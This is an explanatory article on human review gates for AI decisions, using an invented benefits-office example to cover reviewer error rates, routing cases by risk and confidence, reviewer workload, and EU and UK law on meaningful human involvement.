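# Human review gates for AI decisions: how to place them, test the reviewers and act on the results

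## What a review gate does and how reviewers fail

A review gate is a point in a process at which a person must approve, change or reject an AI system's decision before it takes effect. Welfare offices, hospitals, courts and hiring departments use versions of it, and many governments now call for something similar. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. In Canada, for example, a human must make the final decision when a federal agency's automated system is likely to have a high impact. Such rules are meant to combine the speed and uniform treatment of software with a person's judgement and ability to catch mistakes. An organisation must measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, because it cannot learn this just by running a gate.

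### From the AI's output to the final effect

In an invented case, a man applies for a housing benefit, and an AI system compares his application with payroll records. It finds income above the limit and proposes a refusal, which goes into a queue. A caseworker opens it and sees the proposed decision, a confidence score, a one-line reason and links to the documents. The refusal has no effect until she approves it. If she does, the office sends a letter and the man goes without the money unless he appeals.

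Now suppose the refusal is wrong because the payroll record counts one month's wages twice, and a payslip in the file shows this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a reviewer needs to catch and correct such an error, in a framework that grew from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The payslip must be available to the caseworker, and she must notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable way to do so. If approving the refusal takes one click and changing it takes forty minutes of forms, her formal power to change it may have little practical effect.

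*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes a real system in which reviewers lacked the conditions they needed to act. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override the result, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use it. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides.

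### Gates and other kinds of review

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a switch if decisions go ahead by default and the person can only stop or alter them. Software that acts once someone approves therefore differs in kind from software that allows someone a limited time to object, although an older scale of automation treats the two as neighbouring steps. If the caseworker in the benefits office were ill for a day, the refusals would stay unsent under a gate, but would all go out if the software only allowed a period for objections.

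A gate may cover every decision or only selected ones. The European Union briefing gives the example of a welfare eligibility system that should pass a claim to a human operator when income records conflict with the declared income, or when an applicant's hardship is undocumented. Decisions on other claims would take effect without review, so a reviewer could not catch errors in claims the system failed to refer. The briefing warns that automated systems often judge the limits of their own competence badly, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no way to hand the case over.

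Review after a decision takes effect comes too late for that decision. An auditor who reads last month's refusals can have the system adjusted, which helps future claimants. Baum and Laux add that elapsed time does not determine whether a review comes too late. An office that holds its refusals until Friday and releases them only after someone has checked the batch is still reviewing them before they take effect. Some laws also give people a right to request human review after an automated decision has gone against them. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use the right.

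Someone supervising a running system, by contrast, watches a stream of decisions and steps in when something looks wrong, for instance when refusals double after a software update. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for roles like this, outside the chain of decision. In their view, having to click "approve" on every case does not by itself make someone an overseer. Gaube and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include a radiologist who corrects a single AI-generated report. This difference in usage matters when reading the research, because a person may be good at watching for rare alarms but not at judging a queue of files, or the reverse.

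### Four possible results

At a gate the AI's decision is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either approves it or overrides it. (An override is any rejection or change of what the AI decided or recommended.) That gives four possible results, and three rates are enough to say how often each occurs:

- The AI error rate, *q*, is the share of AI decisions reaching the gate that are wrong.
- The detection rate, *h*, is the share of wrong AI decisions that the reviewer overrides.
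- The wrong-override rate, *f*, is the share of correct AI decisions that the reviewer overrides.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 (2%) are wrong and 9,800 are right. Reviewer A catches 80% of the wrong decisions and wrongly overturns 2% of the right ones. Reviewer B, given the same decisions, catches 30% of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns 3% of the right ones.

| Result | Share of all decisions | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
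|---|---|---|---|
| Error caught | *q* × *h* | 160 | 60 |
| Error missed | *q* × (1 − *h*) | 40 | 140 |
| Correct decision approved | (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*) | 9,604 | 9,506 |
| Correct decision overturned | (1 − *q*) × *f* | 196 | 294 |

A overturns more correct decisions than wrong ones because the 2% wrong-override rate applies to 9,800 correct decisions, while the 80% detection rate applies to only 200 wrong ones.

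Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who overrides everything has a perfect detection rate and one who approves everything never overturns a correct decision. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a signal detection task, psychologists' term for telling a real signal from background noise, where *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who only becomes more willing to override will usually raise both. Better reviewing means catching more errors without overturning more correct decisions, or overturning fewer correct decisions without missing more errors.

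All of this assumes that each case has a right answer. There usually is one when a benefit depends on an income limit. But when the decision depends on whether a family is in "exceptional hardship", two competent caseworkers may disagree without either being wrong, and *q*, *h* and *f* then depend on whose judgement the organisation adopts as its standard.

### How reviewers fail

Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have led to a different answer. The approvals may well be correct. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a caseworker who approves every proposal unread is right 98 times in 100, so her daily work gives her little sign of a problem. Her *h* and *f* are both zero, and the gate adds a delay and a signature without changing any decisions. Green observes that lawmakers can encourage rubber-stamping by accident. A rule that restricts only decisions "based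 solely" on automation gives an organisation a reason to add a token human.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, can lead to the same result. People treat the computer's answer as settled and look less hard at everything else. Green describes two kinds of mistake that follow. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the caseworker has the payslip open and signs the refusal anyway. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Experience does not seem to protect people much. The European Union briefing cites an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, and this happened at every level of experience.

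Automation bias and rubber-stamping can occur separately. A reviewer with ninety files to clear before lunch may approve them unread despite distrusting the software. Another may study each file carefully and still give the software's answer too much weight. More time would probably help the hurried reviewer but might do very little for the careful one.

Inconsistency means different decisions on equivalent cases, by different reviewers or by one reviewer at different times. Suppose that reviewers A and B each review a random half of the queue. The gate's expected detection rate is then 55%, but a man whose claim the AI has wrongly refused has an 80% chance of having the error caught if A reviews his file and a 30% chance if B does. The variation can also follow a pattern, with reviewers' discretion adding bias beyond any in the algorithm. Green cites studies of American courts in which judges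 often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same algorithmic risk score.

Reviewers can also override too readily, the opposite fault to rubber-stamping, and this shows up as a high *f*. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant and ordered detention, which raised detention rates. Green counts these overrides as harmful, but a judge may lawfully weigh matters that a risk score leaves out, so it is hard to say how many were mistakes. Police in London made the opposite mistake with live facial recognition, judging the computer's matches correct at three times the actual rate. A general instruction to be more sceptical of the machine might have helped in London but made matters worse in the courts.

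### Why a gate needs testing

An organisation cannot tell from its own log which of these faults it has. The log records approvals and overrides, and a missed error looks the same as a correct approval until someone establishes the right answer by other means. In the invented example, Reviewer B's record would contain 9,646 approvals, including about 140 unmarked missed errors.

Green's main complaint is that policymakers have skipped this step. Of his 41 documents, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input. None requires an agency to test how well people and the algorithm work together before it adopts a system. The policies therefore assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which, on his reading of the research, they have not shown they can do. People discount accurate recommendations, rely on inaccurate ones,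 and typically override the algorithm in the wrong cases. He sees a deeper difficulty in that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green would presume oversight ineffective until experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, show that reviewers can do the job. Monitoring would continue after adoption.

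Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another offence, which no document in the file can settle. It applies less directly to a caseworker who can check a refusal against a payslip and so is better placed to spot an error. Green also notes an exception to the general picture in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child-welfare staff were able to override many of an algorithm's errors. This exception strengthens the case for testing, because it shows that nobody can infer a particular gate's detection rate from the general literature.

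An untested gate can also do harm by reassuring people. According to Green, Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered public concern by calling it a mere "second opinion" subject to human review. If a system defended this way goes wrong, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the human operator absorbs the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. Headlines blamed human error for the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room gave them no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters.

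Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and the people in her cases were operating machinery rather than signing off files. Green describes a case closer to a review gate. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies involved and the police chief blamed the human operators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Elish acknowledges that operators don't always get the blame. After a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians had had almost no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. A caseworker who signed a wrong refusal with the payslip in the file would struggle to argue that she could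 not have known, even if she had only ninety seconds to read the file.

Gaube and colleagues cite both Green and Elish and share their worry about oversight that is only symbolic. They still want people to oversee AI decisions, because technical safeguards don't remove every risk. A model's performance can drift, it can meet conditions its designers did not foresee, and recognising some harms, such as unfair treatment, takes a normative judgement. In one of their examples, software scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and the errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager who sees a warning about the transcript can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. Her review is one of several layers of protection. A technician can look for shifts in the ratings of whole groups that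 can't be seen in a single file, and a compliance officer can decide whether the problem amounts to unfairness.

This is an argument about design, and the paper does not present it as proof that reviewers succeed. The paper applies its documentation template to four domains, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, and reports that it was useful for exposing weak points. It does not measure whether the template helped anyone catch more errors.

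Their framework does set a demanding standard for such a measurement. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, which it can do at three levels: a person takes over when the AI fails (handover), a person finds and corrects its errors (error detection), or person and AI together do better than either would alone (synergy). Reviewer A does well at error detection, catching 160 of 200 errors, but falls short of synergy. A misses 40 errors and overturns 196 correct decisions, which makes 236 wrong outcomes, compared with 200 if nobody had reviewed the AI's decisions. This comparison treats every mistake as equally bad, so A's review might still be worth having if a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful payment.

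## Deciding which AI decisions go to a reviewer

Sending every AI decision to a reviewer can produce more wrong outcomes than sending none, as happened with reviewer A in the invented example. An organisation therefore has to choose which decisions a reviewer sees. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, how likely the AI is to be wrong, when a person can still see the evidence and change the result, and how much reviewer time is available.

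### What makes a decision worth reviewing

The harm from a wrong decision depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. A benefits office that overpays someone by £40 can deduct the money from the next payment. If it wrongly refuses a family help with rent, an appeal may recover the money but not the flat they lost while waiting. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Under a similar approach in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, but high-impact, irreversible or novel ones still need a person.

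The value of a review depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong about the case, as well as on the stakes. If the AI almost never errs on a certain kind of case, a reviewer has few errors to catch and many chances to overturn a correct decision, even when the stakes are high. The error rate for one kind of case can differ greatly from the average. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time overall might be wrong on 0.5% of applicants with one employer and on 12% of those with several (invented figures).

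The gate also has to come at a point where the reviewer can still change the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), written for software teams, recommends finding the decision that turns proposed work into an external effect, such as publishing a change or contacting a customer, and naming the person or role that owns it. In the benefits office, this is the decision to release the refusal letter. The team should then list what the reviewer must establish before approving, and attach to each claim something that could prove it false, such as payslips for the claim that an applicant earns too much. An explanation from the AI counts as evidence only if it helps the reviewer make such a check.

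A gate can come too late even when it comes before the letter. Suppose the software finds two payroll records under similar names, picks the wrong one, discards the other and calculates an income. A caseworker who sees only the income and the proposed refusal cannot spot the mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, warns of approval prompts that arrive after the meaningful decision, are too frequent or are too technical. The office could add a gate where the software chooses a record, or keep both records in the file. It should not ask for approval at every step, because Zhu and Cai point out that this can cancel the benefit of delegating the work.

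### Four ways to route cases

A fixed rule sends a case to a reviewer whenever it meets a stated condition, such as the conflicting income records in the European Union briefing's example. Staff can explain the rule and an auditor can check it. But it covers only the problems its designers foresaw, and the number of cases it sends rises and falls with the caseload, regardless of how many reviewers are working.

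Routing by risk tier groups decisions by how much harm they could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess an automated system before using it and to meet the requirements for its impact level. The assessment is a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Government of Canada guidance describes levels from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). One published set of *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows a system at level 1, whose decisions "may be rendered without direct human involvement". These tiers apply to a whole system, so they cannot separate its easy cases from its hard ones. An office with one high-tier system and too few reviewers still has to decide which cases deserve the most time.

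Confidence scores allow a finer ranking, because the office can send reviewers the cases on which the AI is least sure. This can work well. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested models by having them predict whether they would refuse a request and rate their confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its top rating to 85.4% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. With GPT-5.2, however, 80% of the errors came at the highest confidence level, so an office that reviewed only that model's less confident predictions would have missed most of its mistakes.

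In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three small language models answer questions about company filings. Wang ran each question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. On the main set of questions, between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong. Wang then asked each model how likely its answers were to be true, and simulated an office that had time to review only the 20% rated lowest. Reviewing those answers caught 32% to 37% of all errors, compared with 20% for a random choice. But for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, it caught only 7% of the confident errors, while a random choice would have caught 20%.

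Wang got better results with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With the same amount of review, it caught about 45% of all errors for two of the three models, and for all three it caught more of the confident errors than the models' own ratings did. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most buyers of a commercial service don't have. The probe also became less accurate when Wang moved it from one set of financial questions to another. All three models were small and every answer was a number, so the percentages may not hold for larger systems or other work.

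A confidence score that works for one task can be almost useless for another, so an office has to check it on its own cases. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) examines routing from small language models to larger ones, with no people involved. It measures the chance that an error the larger model could correct ranks as less confident than another answer. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.510 on a hard multilingual test, and 0.612 and 0.705 on two other tests.

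Deciding which cases to review first takes more than an accurate estimate of the chance of error. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate a case's review value by multiplying that chance by how readily a reviewer could correct the error and by its impact, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them deliberately wrong, with room to review 144. Ranking by risk alone or by review value filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but the evidence allowed a definite correction for about 102 of the answers picked by value, compared with only about 43 of those picked by risk.

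Despite this improvement, a breakdown by type of error showed that the value ranking left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of a claim. These answers were hard to correct. Park and colleagues also used fixed rules instead of human reviewers to decide what counted as corrected, and gave no credit for blocking a wrong answer that nobody could correct. Blocking is often valuable at a review gate. For example, a caseworker who cannot work out what a family should receive can still stop a wrongful refusal and ask for more documents.

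Random sampling is the weakest of these methods for catching errors, since reviewing 5% of decisions at random finds at most about 5% of the mistakes. But it doesn't depend on anyone's belief about where the mistakes are.

### Why some unrouted decisions need a reviewer

Whichever method an office uses to pick likely errors, it should also send a random sample of the remaining decisions to a reviewer. Otherwise it can measure the AI's error rate only on the cases it picked. Suppose a payroll company changes its file format and the AI starts reading yearly wages as monthly wages. If no rule covers the change and the AI's confidence scores stay high, the refusals go out unreviewed and the office learns of the error only when people appeal.

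*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a social network where software decides which posts to remove and which to send to a person. Facebook, by the figures they quote, had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers. Reviewers' verdicts also serve as training data, so if the software never sends a certain kind of post to a person, it can't learn that it misjudges those posts. Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. They therefore reserve room in the review queue for one post at a time that is there mainly for what the software can learn from it. The algorithm picks these posts from the kinds it is least sure about, which helps the software learn, but only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many errors the routing misses.

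Choosing some cases for review at random also makes the gate harder to evade. If people learn that claims under £500 never reach a reviewer, they can submit claims for £490. Randomly reviewing some claims of every size makes this riskier.

### When a review is worth its cost

The considerations so far fit into one comparison. Let *K* be the cost of a missed error, *W* the cost of a wrong override and *c* the cost of the review itself. A case has a chance *q* of being wrong, and if it is, the reviewer catches the error with probability *h* and saves *K*. The case has a chance 1 − *q* of being right, and then the reviewer spoils it with probability *f*, at a cost of *W*. The office pays *c* either way. On average, then, a review is worth its cost when

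*q* × *h* × *K* > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *W* + *c*

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *q* gives *q* × (*hK* + *fW*) > *fW* + *c*. The break-even error rate is therefore

*q*\* = (*fW* + *c*) / (*hK* + *fW*)

and a case deserves a review if its chance of error is above *q*\*.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and reviewing takes no resources, the formula reduces to *f* / (*h* + *f*). Reviewer A catches 80% of errors (*h*) and wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions (*f*), which gives 2.4%. The AI in the example was wrong 2% of the time, which is below 2.4%, so A's review increased the number of wrong outcomes.

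Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed error costs the benefits office £500, a wrong override £100 and a review £5. A's break-even rate falls to 7/402, or about 1.7%, so reviewing cases with a 2% chance of error is just worth it. Reviewer B, who catches 30% of errors and wrongly overturns 3% of correct decisions, has a break-even rate of 8/153, or about 5.2%, so the same cases are not worth sending to B. A reviewer who approves everything unread catches no errors, so sending them cases is not worth it at any error rate.

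An office can estimate *h* and *f* by placing cases with known answers in the queue, but *K* and *W* involve judgement, because someone has to decide how to weigh a lost home against a payment made in error. A mistake has a lower *K* if the people affected can get it reversed in practice. The formula also assumes that an override corrects the error, and it doesn't account for laws that require a person to decide regardless of the result.

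### The limit on reviewer time

Several thousand cases may pass the break-even test on a day when the office has time to review a few hundred. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of cases, *L* is the reviewer time each case needs for a proper review, and *C* is the reviewer time available. If 2,000 cases a day each need six minutes, the office needs 200 reviewer-hours a day. With only 36, it can review 18% of the cases properly or give all of them less time than they need.

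Reviewers with too little time may also become more lenient. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Naito shows that extra staff may bring only temporary relief. If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. This argument applies to places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit and AI makes submitting easy. An office that can control its caseload may be able to hire fast enough. Naito describes the limit as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated against real institutions.

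A queueing model by Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, shows what reviewers might do as the limit gets close. AI drafts arrive at random times for a single team. A reviewer glances at each one and estimates the chance, π, that it contains an error. Checking for *r* hours reduces that chance to π*e*^(−κ*r*), where κ stands for the reviewer's skill at finding errors. The first minutes therefore find the most, and each further minute adds less. An error that escapes costs *K*. An hour of checking costs θ, the price of keeping every other task waiting. The reviewer picks the *r* that minimises

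θ*r* + *K*π*e*^(−κ*r*)

At the start, checking reduces the expected loss at a rate of κ*K*π per hour, so it is worth starting only if κ*K*π is greater than θ. Reviewers therefore pass every draft whose risk is below

π\* = θ / (κ*K*)

This is the break-even rule applied to a very short review by someone who never overturns a correct decision. The threshold *q*\* is *c* / (*hK*), and *r* cancels because the review costs θ*r* and catches about κ*r* of the errors.

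The value of an hour of reviewer time, θ, depends on the queue. Average waiting time is proportional to ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the team is busy. That factor is 1 for a team busy half the time and 9 for a team busy 90% of the time. More congestion raises θ, which raises the threshold, so reviewers check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, risky drafts become more common and the team goes from 50% to 62% busy. The threshold rises from about 0.11 to 0.33, so a draft with a 20% chance of error is checked before the change but not after. By their formula, reviewers spend about 46 minutes on a draft with a 50% chance of error before the change and 13 minutes after.

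Reviewers in this model let drafts through because the queue makes checking less worthwhile, not because they are careless or trust the machine too much. Telling them to be more careful would therefore not remove the cause. However, the model is purely theoretical. Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and Bartolucci and Vivo chose the model's numbers for illustration. They also note that more congestion may not raise the threshold under other assumptions.

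Missed errors also take staff time when they come back as complaints and corrections. In another of the paper's illustrations, a task took an average of 51 minutes of human time with AI and an hour by hand. But 15% of the AI drafts contained an error that escaped review and later took a long time to repair. Tasks waited longer with AI than without it until the workload reached about 76% of what the team could have handled by hand. An office that plans reviewer hours should therefore count the hours its staff spend on appeals.

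An organisation can stay within the limit openly in several ways. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that an escalation percentage means little without the expected number of cases, since 5% could be 100 files a day or 1,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load per reviewer for each risk tier, with the organisation slowing the AI down, pausing low-priority work or adding reviewers when the load exceeds that maximum. Naito proposes capping reviewers' hours and carrying unfinished cases over to the next period, which protects the quality of each review but lets a backlog grow if too many cases keep arriving.

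Lykouris and Weng vary the threshold with the length of the queue. Their software sends a post to a person only if the expected harm avoided outweighs the delay to other posts, judged by how many similar posts are already waiting. Fewer posts then get a review at busy times, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, but here the organisation chooses which cases go without review and has a record of them. When hurried reviewers make that choice themselves, the log shows an approval for every case. Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always sees the truth about a post, so their method allocates reviews but doesn't predict their quality.

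### An invented day at the benefits office

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI makes 2,000 decisions a day, 60 of them wrong, and the office has 36 reviewer-hours a day. The office could send every decision to the reviewers, who would have 65 seconds for each and might catch 25% of the errors. Or it could have them spend six minutes each on 320 cases picked by risk, which contain 55% of the errors, and 40 picked at random from the rest. With six minutes per case, reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see.

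| | Review everything | Review selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 2,000 | 360 |
| Time per case | 65 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Errors among the reviewed cases | 60 | about 34 |
| Errors caught | 15 | about 27 |
| Errors missed | 45 | about 33 |

Selective review also means that reviewers overturn fewer correct decisions. If they wrongly overturn 2% of the correct decisions they see, that is about 39 a day when they review everything and about 7 when they review 360 cases. At the costs used above, with reviewer time at £50 an hour, reviewing everything is worth about £1,800 a day after expenses, and selective review is worth about £11,000.

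The result depends on how well the office picks the 320 cases. Selective review catches more errors than skimming everything as long as those cases contain more than about 30% of the errors. If the office picked all 360 cases at random, reviewers would catch about 9 errors, fewer than by skimming. The assumption that the 320 cases contain 55% of the errors is optimistic compared with Wang's results, where the best method found 45% of errors by reviewing 20% of answers. The comparison is rough because about a third of Wang's answers were wrong, so reviewing 20% of them would have missed some errors even with perfect selection.

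The 80% detection rate is uncertain too. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on when to accept an AI agent's work without review, notes that the cases a threshold selects may be harder than average, so reviewers' success can change whenever the threshold moves. In this example, using the threshold works better than reviewing everything as long as detection stays above about 45%.

The 320 selected cases have an error rate of about 10%, far above the 1.7% at which a review by someone like A becomes worthwhile. The rate among the other 1,680 is 1.6%, slightly too low for routine review. Reviewing 40 random cases is still worth the four hours it takes because it helps the office detect errors that the routing misses. On about half of all days the random cases contain no errors, but over 20 working days the office would expect about 13 errors among 800 cases, and reviewers would find about 10. If they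 found 20, the routing would probably be missing something new. Spending those four hours on more high-risk cases would catch at most about three extra errors a day.

About 33 errors still get through each day, and about 26 of them are in decisions that no person has seen. Spreading the same 36 hours over more cases would make each review shorter and might catch fewer errors overall. To let fewer errors through, the office needs more reviewer-hours, better routing or an AI that makes fewer mistakes.

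## What the law counts as real review, and what to record

On the invented day at the benefits office, 1,640 of the 2,000 decisions take effect without a reviewer seeing them. Data protection law gives people particular rights against such decisions. People can have the same rights when a caseworker has approved the decision, because a decision with only token approval still counts as automated in law. An organisation therefore needs to know what counts as real review and keep a record that lets others check whether it happened.

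### When an approved decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a social benefit, for example, has a legal effect. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying on automated processing alone to assess a person's behaviour.

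Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In joint guidelines of 2017, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. If a caseworker approves refusals without reading them, the office's decisions are still solely automated. The office may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An office that thought its caseworkers' signatures took it outside Article 22 may not have arranged these safeguards.

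A reviewer can also come too late in law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score produced by the company SCHUFA can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Similarly, in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the briefing that described Poland's job-seeker algorithm, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says it would presume that a process is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The EDPS offers this as advice on good practice, not as an interpretation of the law. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the rating.

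In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR fine so far. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell below a threshold, with no person involved in the decision. The case began with a complaint from 171 French drivers. Uber plans to appeal. The company says it ended these practices in 2021 and 2022 and that its current policies include human review (Nairametrics, *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*, 2026). Because the regulator found no human involvement at all, the case leaves open how much would have been enough.

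### The British test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An organisation may now make significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Whether a human review was real still matters, because these safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions.

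Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets this phrase in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026). Under the draft, the reviewer should assess the decision when the assessment can still affect it, and should have the ability to influence the outcome and the authority to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and must take into account the data behind the decision. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. As an example of meaningful involvement, the ICO describes a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager who reviews the data before deciding to issue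 a warning.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. It says ad hoc spot checks are insufficient because some decisions never receive one. Selective review did best in the invented example, and the 360 decisions reviewed could pass the test. The other 1,640 would be solely automated, however well the AI performed on the random sample. The office would owe those applicants the safeguards, and in the EU it would also need one of the three legal grounds. Skimming all 2,000 files would probably not help, since few people could weigh the evidence in 65 seconds. Selective review may still be the better choice, but the office has to include the work of handling notices, objections and reconsiderations when it compares the two.

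The ICO's guidance is not final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to publish the final version in summer 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow in 2027 at the earliest. Courts will have to take that code into account. In mid-November the ICO still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. Ministers may also gain a say in what counts as meaningful human involvement. For law enforcement, which has parallel rules, the *Data Protection Act 2018* lets a minister specify by regulation which cases do or do not qualify.

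Many organisations seem to misjudge whether their human involvement is meaningful. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said their tools supported human decisions, but the legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement in practice. The employers took part voluntarily, so the finding may not apply to recruitment as a whole.

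### Checking conditions or testing reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. For certain biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An amending law has postponed the Act's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review.

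An auditor will have to decide whether an organisation complies, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. With a checklist, the auditor confirms that the overseers have been trained and warned about their tendency to trust the system too much, and that there is a stop button. With an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

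A checklist is cheap, and small firms can use it. But reviewer B, who misses 70% of the AI's errors, could pass one with a training certificate and a working stop button. Langer and colleagues warn that a checklist may lead auditors to assume that oversight works. An empirical test avoids this assumption, but it needs specialists to design it and interpret the results. Those results may not apply to another office, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test when the software or the staff change. Some requirements are also hard to test because there is no agreed right answer. Definitions of fairness, for instance, conflict. Without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

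Langer and colleagues suggest combining tests and checklists, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would not catch reviewer B, whose checklist could be clear. A better reason to combine them is that each provides information the other lacks. A test estimates how often reviewers catch errors, but it does not show a man whose claim the office refused whether anyone considered his payslip. A record of his case might show that, but even a full set of records would not show how many errors the reviewers missed.

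*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out conditions for effective review, each with an indicator, which together fall somewhere between a checklist and a full test. The paper is about software security, but the conditions would suit a benefits office too.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can do the task without the AI | Share of planted errors caught when working unaided |
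| There is enough time | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
| The evidence and the AI's uncertainty are at hand | Missing fields in decision records |
| The reviewer judges before seeing the AI's answer | Share of decisions with a first view on record; rate of disagreement |
| The reviewer stays alert | Planted errors caught over time; override rate compared with the AI's error rate |
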